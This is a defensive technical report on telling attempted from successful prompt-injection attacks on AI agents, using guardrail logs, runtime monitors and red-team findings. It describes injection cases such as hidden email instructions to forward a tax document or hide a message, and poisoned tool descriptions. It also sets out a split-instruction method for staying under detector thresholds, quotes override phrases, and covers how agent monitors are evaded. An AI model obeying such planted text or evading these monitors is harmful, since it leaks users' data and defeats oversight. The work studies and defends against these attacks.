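# Identifying active attacks on AI agents by combining input validation logs, runtime alerts and penetration-test findings

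## The difference between an attempted and a successful attack on an agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, files, browsers and databases. A person states a goal, and the model picks a step, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, notes that agents normally run without continuous human intervention. A manipulated step can therefore take effect before anyone reviews it.

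Attackers usually manipulate an agent through prompt injection, giving the model text that it wrongly treats as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types that text into the agent's input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in content that the agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. The indirect attacker needs no access to the agent, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. An agent may read dozens of tool results in one task, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an attacker could have written any of them.

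The weakness comes from the way language models take in text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and the task data into a single input. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, said at a conference that no reliable mechanism ranks the system's instructions above content the agent has retrieved (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Operators should probably expect some injections to get through, and they need a way to tell which ones did.

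### The email agent

Suppose an employee asks an email agent that can search the mailbox, open attachments and send mail to summarise the morning's unread messages. One message, from an outsider, contains an instruction, invisible on screen, for any assistant that reads it to forward the firm's latest tax document to an outside address. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes almost the same case as a hypothetical risk for the company's browser agent. The agent may ignore the instruction and write the summary, or it may obey and send the document to a stranger.

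Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, described a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. One message carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant summarising the inbox. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino does not report how many assistants followed the instructions. The findings show that attackers are planting instructions, but not that the instructions work.

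An attack can stop at any of several steps between planting the text and obtaining the document. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) reports how many attacks reached each step in a public contest against a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. For each submission, the organisers separately recorded whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether a detector flagged it, whether the model called the send tool, and whether the recipient and content were correct. A flag disqualified the entry, but the organisers still recorded what the model did, so the data include the likely effect of attacks that a working filter would have stopped. The first phase drew about 371,000 submissions.

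| Stage reached | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the send tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Recipient also right | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content also right | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 in the bottom left cell counted as full successes, fewer than 1% of all submissions. About 19% of the flagged emails led to a call to the send tool, against 4% of the unflagged ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues read this as a trade-off for the attacker, since wording that influences the model also tends to trigger the detector. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because the unflagged column includes entries to levels that had no detector, only a defence that marks untrusted text so that the model will disregard commands in it. The two models in the contest, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, are also old by now, so the percentages should not be applied to current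 agents, though the sequence of steps still applies.

### Guardrails, runtime detection and testing

A guardrail is a check around the model that allows, flags, alters or blocks an input, output or tool call. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) implements 13 defences and sorts them by what they act on. Some filter or rewrite the text going into the model, some limit which tools it can use, some examine a proposed tool call, and some clean the content a tool returns. For the email agent, one guardrail might strip invisible text from incoming messages, and another might withdraw the send tool whenever the employee has asked only for a summary. Each time a guardrail checks an input, it can write a log entry called a validation record, and it should do this even for inputs it lets through.

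Runtime detection monitors the agent's tool calls, its use of accounts and credentials, and the processes, files and network traffic it touches. A runtime alert is a warning triggered by this behaviour, for instance when the email agent sends an attachment to an address the firm has never dealt with. Runtime detection can overlap with guardrails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a monitor that compares an agent's planned actions with the user's original intent before the agent carries them out. Such a monitor could both block a call and raise an alert about it. Investigators go back to the trace, the ordered record of one session's prompts, tool calls, arguments and results.

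Organisations also pay people to attack their systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes penetration testing as an attempt to establish whether testers can exploit vulnerabilities to compromise an application, its data or its surroundings. A red-team exercise is broader. In NIST's description, a simulated adversary tries, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. Both can produce test findings, which are documented attack paths with the conditions each one needs and the success rate the testers measured.

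Security staff usually collect logs and alerts in a security information and event management (SIEM) system. NIST's *Security Information and Event Management (SIEM) Tool* entry defines it as an application that gathers security data from many components and presents it through one interface. A SIEM can also run rules across those logs, so it is a natural place to combine an agent's records.

### What an alert can mean

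The problem of telling attempted attacks from successful ones is older than AI agents. In *Using Alert Verification to Identify Successful Intrusion Attempts*, Kruegel, Robertson and Vigna describe three possibilities when a network sensor raises an alert: it has correctly identified a successful attack, it has correctly identified an attack that failed to meet its objective, or it has mistaken an ordinary event for an attack (a false alarm). Their example of a failed attack is the Code Red worm, which could infect only Microsoft's web server, reaching a Linux machine. The sensor is right to report an attack, but the machine is unaffected.

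If the email agent reads the planted line and forwards the tax document, the alert marks a successful attack. If a guardrail removes the line, or the model reads it and carries on summarising, the alert marks a real attack that failed. If the flagged message was the firm's accountant writing "please send me the tax document", the alert is a false alarm.

Kruegel and colleagues use the term "alert verification" for checking which of these an alert represents, and their tool sharply reduced false alarms and alerts about failed attacks. Verification can use the target's configuration to determine whether the attack could have succeeded. An email agent with no send tool is like the Linux server in this respect. Verification can also look for traces of success, which here would be a call to the send tool with the outside address in its arguments and a matching entry on the mail server.

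A properly patched server resists the same exploit every time, but a language model can respond differently to the same text on different runs. When CAISI tried five attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25. A failed injection is therefore rather poor evidence that the agent is immune, though it is good evidence about that one session. If the attacker sends the same email to forty colleagues, each of their sessions needs checking.

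Active exploitation here means a successful attack by a real adversary, one that is changing or has changed what a deployed agent does. This is narrower than an established use of the term. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, and *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, its guide to the catalogue, also counts failed attempts as active exploitation. That suits the catalogue's purpose, since an attempt anywhere is a reason for everyone to patch. But the operator of the email agent has to decide whether to suspend it and start recovering documents, and a failed attempt calls for a different response from a successful one.

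Even so, the line between an attempted and a successful attack is a little blurred. In the table above, 4,200 unflagged emails got the model to call the send tool, but with the wrong recipient or content. The contest scored them as failures, but an operator whose agent had mailed the wrong document to a stranger would not. Under the definition given here, that is active exploitation, because the planted text changed what the agent did.

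### Why no single record settles the question

The guardrail's flag in the validation record may mean that the outsider's message contained an attack and the guardrail stopped it, or that the message was harmless. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that real emails usually contain instructions, and they ran their detectors on 1,000 ordinary messages from the Enron archive, a public collection of one company's correspondence. Individual detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and 5.7% of the messages, and a rule that counted a flag from any detector wrongly flagged 10%. An unflagged message may still be an attack, since the contest counted an email as a full success only if no detector caught it. If the guardrail flags messages without blocking them, the record also doesn't show what the agent did next.

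A runtime alert is closer to the harm but can still be ambiguous. It may show that the agent sent a document to an outside address, but the employee may have asked for that. Chen and colleagues faced this difficulty when measuring attacks, because sending a message or changing a file can be the attacker's goal or an authorised part of the task, so they recorded two figures. On an agent with no defences, the attacker's exact goal was achieved in 13.3% of attacked runs, while 53.9% of runs contained either that outcome or some call capable of changing outside data. With a pair of defences in place, exact success fell to 0.4%, but the wider figure fell only to 47.9%, and the agent completed the user's task in 75% of attacked runs. Most of those calls were presumably ordinary work, so an alert on every one would mostly produce false alarms.

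Hijacked agents can also look normal. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a tool connected to a procurement agent and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs appear legitimate. The user may not notice either. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which most scenarios required an attack to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. In one scenario, a planted instruction made the assistant mark an urgent deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user saw an ordinary list of messages. Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

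Those rates are test results, and they show the limits of the third record. The participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues say their figures are an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and do not estimate how often real attacks happen. Success rates also depend heavily on who is testing. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks aimed at one model, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%.

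A test finding that the email agent forwards documents on command is a good reason to fix the agent, but it is not evidence that an outsider has tried the attack. CISA makes the same distinction for software and does not count security research or proof-of-concept code as active exploitation. A red team's tests on the live system can also be mistaken for an attack, because they may set off the same flags and alerts as a criminal would.

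The records are much more informative together. Suppose a guardrail flagged the outsider's message at 9:02, and at 9:03 the agent forwarded the tax document to the address hidden in that message. Suppose also that the employee had asked only for a summary, and that testers had shown last month that this route works. Neither the accountant's request nor a failed attack would then explain the facts. The people defending an agent have two jobs, and the first is to recognise live attacks from combined evidence like this. They have to do it quickly because, according to Fogel in Poireault's account, attacks on agents can unfold in minutes or hours.

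The other job is to use what defenders learn to improve the guardrails. OpenAI says it internally emulates techniques it observes outside attackers using and changes its defences in response. Failed attacks need no emergency response, but they are worth keeping for this purpose because wording that failed once may work on another run. False alarms need more care. If staff mistake the accountant's email for an attack and write a rule from it, the guardrail will keep blocking the accountant.

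## What input validation logs record and what they can prove

A validation record covers only the text that a guardrail examined. If the email agent's guardrail checks only the employee's request, it will pass "summarise my unread messages" even when one of those messages contains an attack.

### Where the checks sit

Text reaches the model by several routes. The user types a message. Some applications search a document store and add the matching passages to the prompt. Tools return results, such as the body of an email or a web page. The model also receives a description of what each tool does and how to call it. An outsider may be able to plant text in documents, tool results and tool descriptions, and a check on only the user's message will not catch it.

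In *Securing AI agents*, Matsuzaki demonstrated an attack of this kind for Datadog, a monitoring company that sells one of the guardrails used in the demonstration. A user asked an agent to read and summarise an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub. The issue contained an instruction to call a second tool, fetch a secret (a dummy password) and include it in the reply. Datadog's guardrail passed the user's message and the call that fetched the issue as safe. It flagged the issue text as an indirect prompt injection, then flagged the call to the secrets tool, the result of that call and the final answer. If Datadog had checked only the user's message, its log would have contained a single pass, even though the session ended with the secret in the reply. Each check took between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, and the six together took more than ten, so operators have a reason to leave some out.

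Commercial products also leave gaps that are easy to overlook. Microsoft's Foundry platform can check an agent's user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output, but the two tool checks are still in preview. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model, so if the operator gives the agent a guardrail without the tool checks, tool traffic goes unscanned. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails in the company's toolkit for building agents run only for the first agent in a chain, and tool guardrails run only on the function tools to which the developer attaches them. A second agent that reads web pages for the first could therefore have no check on what it reads.

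Tool descriptions are probably the easiest route to miss. Foundry has no separate check for them. Matsuzaki's sample code sends the tool definitions to the model separately from the messages it submits for checking, so an instruction hidden in a description would go unchecked. The tool's supplier writes the description, and the model may read it even in sessions that never use the tool. Operators can check descriptions when they install a tool and whenever the text changes, and log the results like any other check.

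### What each kind of check writes to the log

A pattern rule searches for fixed words or phrases. In AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application*, the log entry for a word rule contains the matched string and the action taken. An investigator can read the phrase and quickly judge whether it came from an attacker or an ordinary user. But a rule finds only wording that someone has listed.

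Logs can also omit the reason for a match. Sample code in Singh and Nagdev (2025), *Part 2* of a series on Microsoft's Defender for Cloud blog, rejects prompts containing phrases such as "disregard your system prompt". The code passes the reason to the logger, but the function that formats log entries keeps only a fixed list of fields, which doesn't include the reason. This part of the code also doesn't set the pass-or-fail field, so a search for failed checks would miss the rejection. Singh and Nagdev describe their samples as stubs, and these problems would presumably be fixed in a real deployment, but sending a test attack through any logging system is a useful way to check what it records.

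A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples of attacks and ordinary text. The logged output varies considerably between vendors. AWS's classifier for prompt attacks reports its confidence as none, low, medium or high, together with the filter strength and the action. Microsoft's Prompt Shields returns only true or false, but gives a separate result for the user's prompt and for each document, which helps an investigator locate the attack. A numerical score can be less informative than it looks. Oracle's *Guardrails for OCI Generative AI*, for example, describes a prompt-injection score that is typically either 0.0 or 1.0. According to the IT company Classmethod, a newer AWS service returns a number from 0 to 1 and leaves the decision to the operator's code.

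The third kind of check uses a language model as a judge. In OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the judge checks whether proposed tool calls and tool results fit the user's goal. Its log entry is the most detailed of the three, with the verdict, a confidence score, the threshold, the user's goal, the action under review and the recent conversation. The entry can also include the judge's observations and evidence, but OpenAI recommends turning these off in production. Doing so cut median response time by 40% on average in its tests.

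A judge's verdict applies only to the question the judge was given. In OpenAI's sample entry, the judge reviewed a weather lookup for a user who wanted the weather and found nothing wrong with it. The verdict is "not flagged", with a confidence of 0.1, even though the recent conversation includes a demand to ignore previous instructions and reveal the system prompt, which looks like an attempted attack.

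### The fields of a usable record

singhabhi (2025), in *Part 3*, of the Microsoft series, published in December 2025, prints a sample record from a customer-support chatbot. The table compares it with the fields that an investigator of an agent attack would need.

| Field | Purpose | In the December 2025 sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Place the check before or after a tool call | Yes |
| Session and request identifiers | Find the other events in the session | Yes |
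| Source of the content | Tell the user's words from an outsider's email | No |
| Content hash | Find the same text in other sessions | For the prompt only |
| Score | See how close the text came to a flag | No |
| Threshold | Interpret the score | No |
| Rule and detector version | Compare records across updates | No |
| Action taken | Establish whether the text reached the model | No, only PASS or FAIL |

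The sample also includes the user's identity and network address, the application's name and the model. The identity and address are useful when the user is the attacker, but in an indirect injection they identify the victim. Blocking that address would then block the employee whose inbox received the email.

The source field needs more detail than some products provide. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* requires developers to label text as either INPUT or OUTPUT, and Matsuzaki's code submits the fetched GitHub issue as OUTPUT. A later reader could easily mistake the outsider's text for the agent's own answer. A better entry for the email agent would name the mail tool and include the message's identifier, so the investigator can find the original.

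A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and identical texts give identical hashes. The hash must cover the text that the guardrail checked. If the same malicious email reaches forty colleagues, a hash of the email will link their sessions. A hash of each user's prompt will instead link everyone who typed "summarise my unread messages". One of singhabhi's rules would flag that as a coordinated attack, because it raises an alarm when five users send the same prompt within an hour.

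Scores mean little without the threshold and the detector's version. A score of 0.66 is just below a threshold of 0.70 but well above one of 0.50, and a retrained detector may score the same email differently.

Microsoft's telemetry library for agents has a guardrail record that fills several of these gaps. It has fields for the kind of content checked, the decision, the guardrail and policy versions, a hash of the input, and whether the guardrail altered the content. Only the kind of content and the decision are required. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* describes a companion record with an optional field for the score. Neither record has a threshold field, so an operator must add one or keep every old version of the policy.

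OWASP's AI Exchange, a guide to threats against AI systems and controls for them, covers many of the same topics. Its "monitor use" control, in *Input threats*, recommends that operators log who used the model and when, the inputs and outputs, the detection signals triggered, the model version and any blocking. It also recommends logging changes to the detectors. Without those entries, an operator may not know whether flags stopped because the attacker gave up or because someone loosened a rule.

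OWASP also recommends tamper-evident logs, which let investigators check whether anyone has altered an entry since the incident. Because a model can give different outputs for the same input, OWASP says that signing the output alone proves little, and that the signature should also cover the input and the conditions of the run, such as the model version. It recommends keeping an agent's audit trail in storage that the agent cannot modify, which seems sensible because an attacker may control the agent.

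### Why passed inputs and low scores are worth keeping

Suppose the email agent's guardrail flags anything that scores 0.70 or more, and an outsider splits an instruction across five short emails. The outsider gives an address for "the archive" in one, asks assistants to keep the archive complete in another, and mentions in a third that tax documents belong there. In the last two, the outsider asks for prompt filing and no confirmation messages. The emails score 0.61, 0.58, 0.66, 0.63 and 0.67. A log that holds only verdicts will show five passes, as it would for five ordinary emails.

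With the scores, the session looks odd. If one ordinary email in fifty scored between 0.55 and 0.70, and scores were independent of each other, a session in which the agent read twenty ordinary emails would contain five or more such scores only about four times in 100,000. Real scores are not independent. A security analyst who receives newsletters about prompt injection will produce runs of scores in this range, and so might a manager who writes only in commands. The five scores are therefore a good reason to open the trace, which shows that one sender wrote all five emails, and to run those emails through the detector again as a single text, but not to suspend the agent. The operator can estimate the one-in-fifty figure only by keeping the scores of ordinary emails that passed.

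Averaging the scores would hide the problem, because the average here is 0.63, the same as for a single email with that score. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that twenty suspicious turns score no higher than one under a weighted average. Corll's alternative combines the highest single score with the share of turns that look suspicious and the variety of attack types among them. On 588 attack conversations and 10,066 ordinary ones, it caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the ordinary conversations.

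*THRD* (2026), a defence for chatbots, provides some evidence that early scores are often ambiguous. When it scored multi-turn attacks, most first turns fell in the middle of its risk scale. The share in the highest band was 69% at the second turn and 92% by the fourth. Both studies used chats in which the user was the attacker. An agent's inbox mixes text from many senders, so a method like Corll's would probably work better there if it grouped scores by sender or document as well as by session, though neither study tested this.

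When defenders learn of a new attack, they can search the records of inputs that passed validation for the same hash and find out who received it earlier. Operators may have to request these records. AWS returns results for checks that detected nothing only if the developer requests the full output, and even then omits these results for word filters and for pattern rules that look for sensitive information.

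### What follows from each verdict

A block on incoming text is good evidence of an attempted attack, though it may be a false alarm. It shows that the guardrail stopped that text on that route, but the attacker may have put the same text in an attachment or sent it to a colleague whose agent has no guardrail. By default, OpenAI's toolkit starts input guardrails at the same time as the model and its tool calls, so an agent may act before the check finishes. Investigators should compare the time of the block with the time of the first tool call.

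A block later in the session is more serious. If a guardrail stops the email agent from sending the tax document to the address in the planted text, the model has already followed the attacker's instruction. Matsuzaki makes this point about Amazon's managed agents, where the operator's check runs only after the model has chosen a tool. If the attacker was real, this is active exploitation, even though the block may have prevented the harm.

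When a guardrail flags text without blocking it, the investigator has to check what the agent did next to learn whether the attack succeeded. Matsuzaki had switched blocking off to observe the full attack, and on Amazon's platform the guardrail detected the secret but the agent still leaked it. By contrast, most flagged emails in the LLMail-Inject contest did not lead to a successful attack.

A pass proves little, because the detector may have missed the attack. OpenAI measured the share of misaligned actions its judge caught when the threshold was high enough to keep false alarms to 1%. GPT-5 caught 58% as the judge, and the three other models tested, including the default, caught none. The test set had only 97 harmless examples, so a single false alarm would have broken the 1% limit, and the zeros may reflect the small number of examples as much as the judges' ability. Still, a pass at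 such a setting would be weak evidence of safety.

Some passes do not even show that a check took place. In Matsuzaki's sample code, if the guardrail service fails while in detection-only mode, the program returns the same values as for clean text, so an outage would look like a run of passes. Singh and Nagdev's code writes PASS whenever the model call finishes without an error, so it would presumably also write PASS if a filter flagged the prompt but let it through. Operators should record "check failed" and "check not run" as separate outcomes.

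### The cost of keeping prompts

An email agent's prompts may contain salaries, medical appointments and password resets. A log that copies them gives thieves a second place to find this information, and more staff may have access to the log than to the mailbox. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, requires any tool that captures prompts to let operators turn this off, for reasons that include privacy and data volume. OpenTelemetry also advises against capturing user input and model output by default, and Microsoft's agent library records the checked text only if the operator opts in. But stored prompts and responses help staff classify an alert and work out what the user intended, so Microsoft's Defender product has an option to save them with alerts.

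As a compromise, Singh and Nagdev suggest keeping a hash and a cleaned-up sample of the first 80 characters, and leaving out full prompts that contain personal data or credentials. The hash matches only exact copies of an attack, because even an extra space changes it. Standardising spacing and capitals before hashing helps a little, but it doesn't help with rewording. Hashes of short or predictable text can also reveal that text, because anyone can hash a guess and compare. For example, the hash in the Microsoft sample record is of "foo", a widely recognised programmer's placeholder, followed by a line break. A keyed hash, which requires a secret key to compute, prevents outsiders from testing guesses.

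The 80-character sample is harder to defend. An attacker can put the instruction in the fifth paragraph, and the opening line may contain the personal details the operator wanted to avoid storing. It would be better to log the passage that triggered the check or, if the text passed, the identifier of the original email, which stays in the mailbox under the mailbox's access rules.

Redaction can also destroy evidence. If a tool strips every email address from the log, it removes the address where the attacker wanted the document sent, and the investigator can't match it to the agent's outgoing mail. Replacing each address with its own code, used in every log, preserves the match. Short notes about the content can also survive redaction. Microsoft's finding record allows entries such as "field:bcc", which would point to a hidden recipient, but forbids personal data in them.

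OWASP recommends keeping logs long enough for analysis, within legal and contractual limits, and notes that some European rules call for keeping records for several years. It also recommends forensic holds, which stop routine deletion from destroying evidence during an investigation. An operator might keep the structured fields and keyed hashes for a year or more and the redacted text for thirty days, with longer storage for sessions under investigation. If an attack is discovered on day forty, after the redacted text has been deleted, the investigator can still find every session that received a known malicious email, but will have little chance of recognising a malicious email that nobody has identified yet.

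## How runtime detection recognises a hijacked agent

Planted text does little harm until the agent acts on it. To forward a tax document, a hijacked email agent has to call one tool to find the document and another to send it, and both calls appear in the trace. These calls stay much the same however the attacker words the instruction. A detector that checks only tool calls will miss attacks on the agent's reply, such as an instruction to leave one message out of a summary, because they require no tool call.

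A hijacked agent's tool calls are hard to recognise because the agent makes them with its own tools and permissions. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the "confused deputy" problem in computer security, in which an outsider tricks a privileged program into misusing its authority. *HARDE* (2026), which presents a system for monitoring agents, describes a user asking an agent to upload some new files to GitHub. An instruction hidden in a repository file led the agent to propose inviting a new collaborator. Developers often send such invitations, so only the user's request and the source of the instruction show that this one was an attack.

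*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in 4,047 agent sessions. On the measures of system activity that best separated attacked sessions from ordinary ones, the median session looked the same in both groups, and the groups differed only in roughly the top tenth of values.

Researchers have paid much more attention to agents' inputs than to their actions. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with prompt injection and similar attacks on the agent's input, and 4.7% with weaknesses in its actions, such as tool misuse. Most of the detectors below are therefore new, and most of the evidence for them comes from benchmarks.

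### Fixed rules on tool calls and permissions

The simplest detector checks the tool's name, the arguments, the calling account and the result code against predefined rules, and raises an alert when one matches. Mooney's *MCP security risks* gives examples for Datadog's SIEM. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.) One rule matches semicolons and vertical bars in a search query, because attackers use these characters to attach a second command to the first. Other rules could fire when a new user calls an administrative tool, or when permission errors suddenly increase, which may mean that a hidden prompt is making the agent try to open a resource it can't access.

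Like the pattern rules that check inputs, these rules are easy to interpret and work best when the dangerous content has a fixed form. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a filter at Uber that searches prompts to coding agents for passwords and access keys. Of the 212 credentials it reported, 206 were real. But Li and colleagues say such checks fail when detection depends on what a tool does, what happened in the session before the call, or what company policy allows. The GitHub invitation contained no secret or suspicious characters, and a rule against all invitations would block ordinary work.

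Operators can sometimes avoid this problem by tying the rule to the task, as with the guardrail that removes the send tool when the employee wants only a summary. A person or program then has to classify the request correctly.

### Statistical models of sequences and content

A defender can also fit a model to past sessions and look for new ones that differ. Mooney describes one rule that raises an alert when the number of tool calls differs from its usual level, and another that raises an alert when the content of a query is unusual. The first would catch an agent stuck in a loop of failed requests, but would probably miss a hijack that needs only one or two extra calls.

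*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested how much a classifier can learn from a whole session. The study represented each session as a graph with one node per tool call. It linked consecutive calls, as well as any two calls where text from the first one's result reappeared in the second one's arguments, as happens when an agent reads a file and emails its contents.

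Zavrak described the tool calls in two ways. The metadata version used the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response. The content version used embeddings of the arguments and the response. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A classifier then turned the description of the session into a score.

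The main dataset, RAS-Eval, covers 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web search. It supplied 605 ordinary sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In the attacked sessions, the attacker altered the arguments of tool calls, their results or, in 82% of cases, both. This differs somewhat from planting an instruction in an email, though the trace may look similar.

The results depended heavily on how Zavrak split the sessions between training and testing. With a random split, the same task can appear in both sets. Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can score well by recognising the task instead of the attack. Zavrak therefore also tried a task-disjoint split, with 70% of the tasks for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing. The table gives the AUROC for one neural network under both splits. AUROC is the probability that the detector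 scores a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Information used | Random split | Test tasks kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With metadata alone, a detector that did quite well on the random split was not much better than guessing on unfamiliar tasks. Including content improved detection much more than changing the classifier did. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.975 on the task-disjoint split using pooled embeddings, without information about the order of the calls. The best graph network scored 0.917. At its default threshold, XGBoost caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of ordinary ones, which would cause many false alarms in a busy organisation.

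Results will probably be worse in practice, for several reasons. When the attacker changed only the arguments, a graph network caught 37% of attacks, although this figure comes from one run with 57 such sessions. This is a concern for the email agent, where changing one address can turn a legitimate message into a leak. On ATBench, a second dataset in which sessions typically had two or three tool calls, the best classifier reached only 0.784. The attacked RAS-Eval sessions all came from one model, while the ordinary ones came from eight. Zavrak found no sign that metadata revealed which model had produced a session, but could not rule out that the content classifiers had partly learned the writing style of the model behind the attacked sessions.

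### Monitors that compare actions with the request

A language-model monitor compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request. One example is AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an auditor of the agent's chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it acts. According to Meta's documentation page, *AlignmentCheck*, the tool gives a second model the user's stated objective and the trace so far, in a prompt with a few worked examples, and asks it for signs that the agent has departed from its task. If the monitor finds such a departure, LlamaFirewall stops the agent.

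Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes a travel agent that reads a poisoned review site. Hidden text tells the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside address. An input classifier checks the page first. If it misses the instruction, the agent may start summarising the chat history, which has nothing to do with planning a beach trip. AlignmentCheck should then stop the agent before it makes the web request that would send the data out.

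In Meta's tests, AlignmentCheck, running on Llama 4 Maverick, caught 83% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*. The dataset was proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the figures. LlamaFirewall reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, from 17.6% to 1.7%. That result includes the effect of the input classifier, so it doesn't show how much AlignmentCheck contributed. Chennabasappa and colleagues called AlignmentCheck "still experimental" in 2025, although Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in production.

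The OpenAI judge described in the previous section makes a similar comparison. In one of its examples, a user asks for a meeting with a colleague, and the agent books it but also fetches the user's bank accounts. In a second set of OpenAI results, with false alarms limited to 1%, the default model caught 98.6% of misaligned actions and GPT-5 caught 99.8%, compared with 58% for GPT-5 in the results reported earlier. This gap suggests that performance depends heavily on the test examples or the version of the judge, so operators should probably measure a monitor on their own traffic. The typical delay was 1.5 seconds with the default model and 4 seconds with GPT-5.

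A monitor needs a capable model to recognise planted actions. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models by giving them the user's request, the tool output containing the injection and the agent's calls. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 separated planted calls from requested ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 or more, but GPT-4o often could not tell them apart.

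Reading the agent's reasoning isn't always enough to detect a hijack. In one of Jia and colleagues' cases, an injection asked a banking agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had mentioned neither the password nor the planted text, and had concluded only that the user's message was unclear. It then changed the password. Monitors that read only the first half of the reasoning scored the risk near zero, while judges that examined simulations of the agent's next calls scored it near certain.

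A hijacking is also harder to detect when the user's request is vague. Sending a tax document is outside the scope of "summarise my unread messages", but it might be part of "deal with my inbox". Giving the monitor more context can help. The detector that Li and colleagues built for Uber first screens each session with one model, then passes suspicious ones to a second model that can read a tool's source code, company policies and descriptions of known attacks. On their benchmark, it caught 28 of 42 attacks and flagged none of the 260 ordinary tasks. Removing access to source code reduced the share of attacks caught from 67% to 57%. In production, however, analysts judged 49% of the alerts that reached them to be false. Li and colleagues also list attempts to influence the monitor as a risk, since it has to read text that an attacker may have written.

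### Detectors that read the model's internals

MindGuard (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to detect poisoned tool descriptions by looking inside the model for the source of a decision. In their example, a user asks the agent to create a directory, but another tool's description says the agent must first read a file containing login keys, and the agent obeys. It never calls the poisoned tool, so its call log contains only a legitimate file reader.

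MindGuard relies on attention, the set of weights that a language model uses to combine information from earlier text as it generates each new word. It divides the context into the user's request, each tool's description and any earlier results. It discards words that attract strong attention regardless of their meaning, then adds up the squared attention scores from each part of the context to the new call. Squaring reduces the effect of many tiny scores. The result is a weight for each part of the context, which MindGuard uses to compute an anomaly score for every tool that the agent did not call:

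anomaly score = weight of the uncalled tool's description ÷ (weight of the user's request + weight of the called tool's description)

In the directory example, suppose the poisoned description has a weight of 0.6, the user's request 0.2 and the file reader's description 0.3. The score is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 1.2. With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard would flag the call and identify the poisoned tool as its source. It calculates separate scores for the choice of tool and for the arguments, so it can also detect a description that changes only the recipient of an email.

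With that threshold and the model Qwen3-8B, MindGuard caught 91.2% of poisoned calls. It flagged 0.9% of the normal calls that the agent made despite a poisoned description in its context, and none of the calls made with clean descriptions. A threshold of 0.5 raised the catch rate to 97.1% but raised those false-positive rates to 13.1% and 1.5% respectively. When MindGuard detected an attack, it identified the tool responsible at least 95% of the time across the models tested. It added less than a second of delay.

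Many operators can't use this method because it needs the model's attention scores, which commercial services generally don't provide. Wang and colleagues intend it mainly for model providers and for organisations running open models themselves. They tested only fairly small models. They acknowledge that attention isn't strictly causal and that they haven't proved the method works against an attacker who tries to keep the attention scores low.

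A more basic limitation for the email agent is that the published score covers tool descriptions, while the outsider's instruction arrives in the result of a tool call. Extending the score to results might not be easy, because an agent replying to an email has good reason to take the address from that email.

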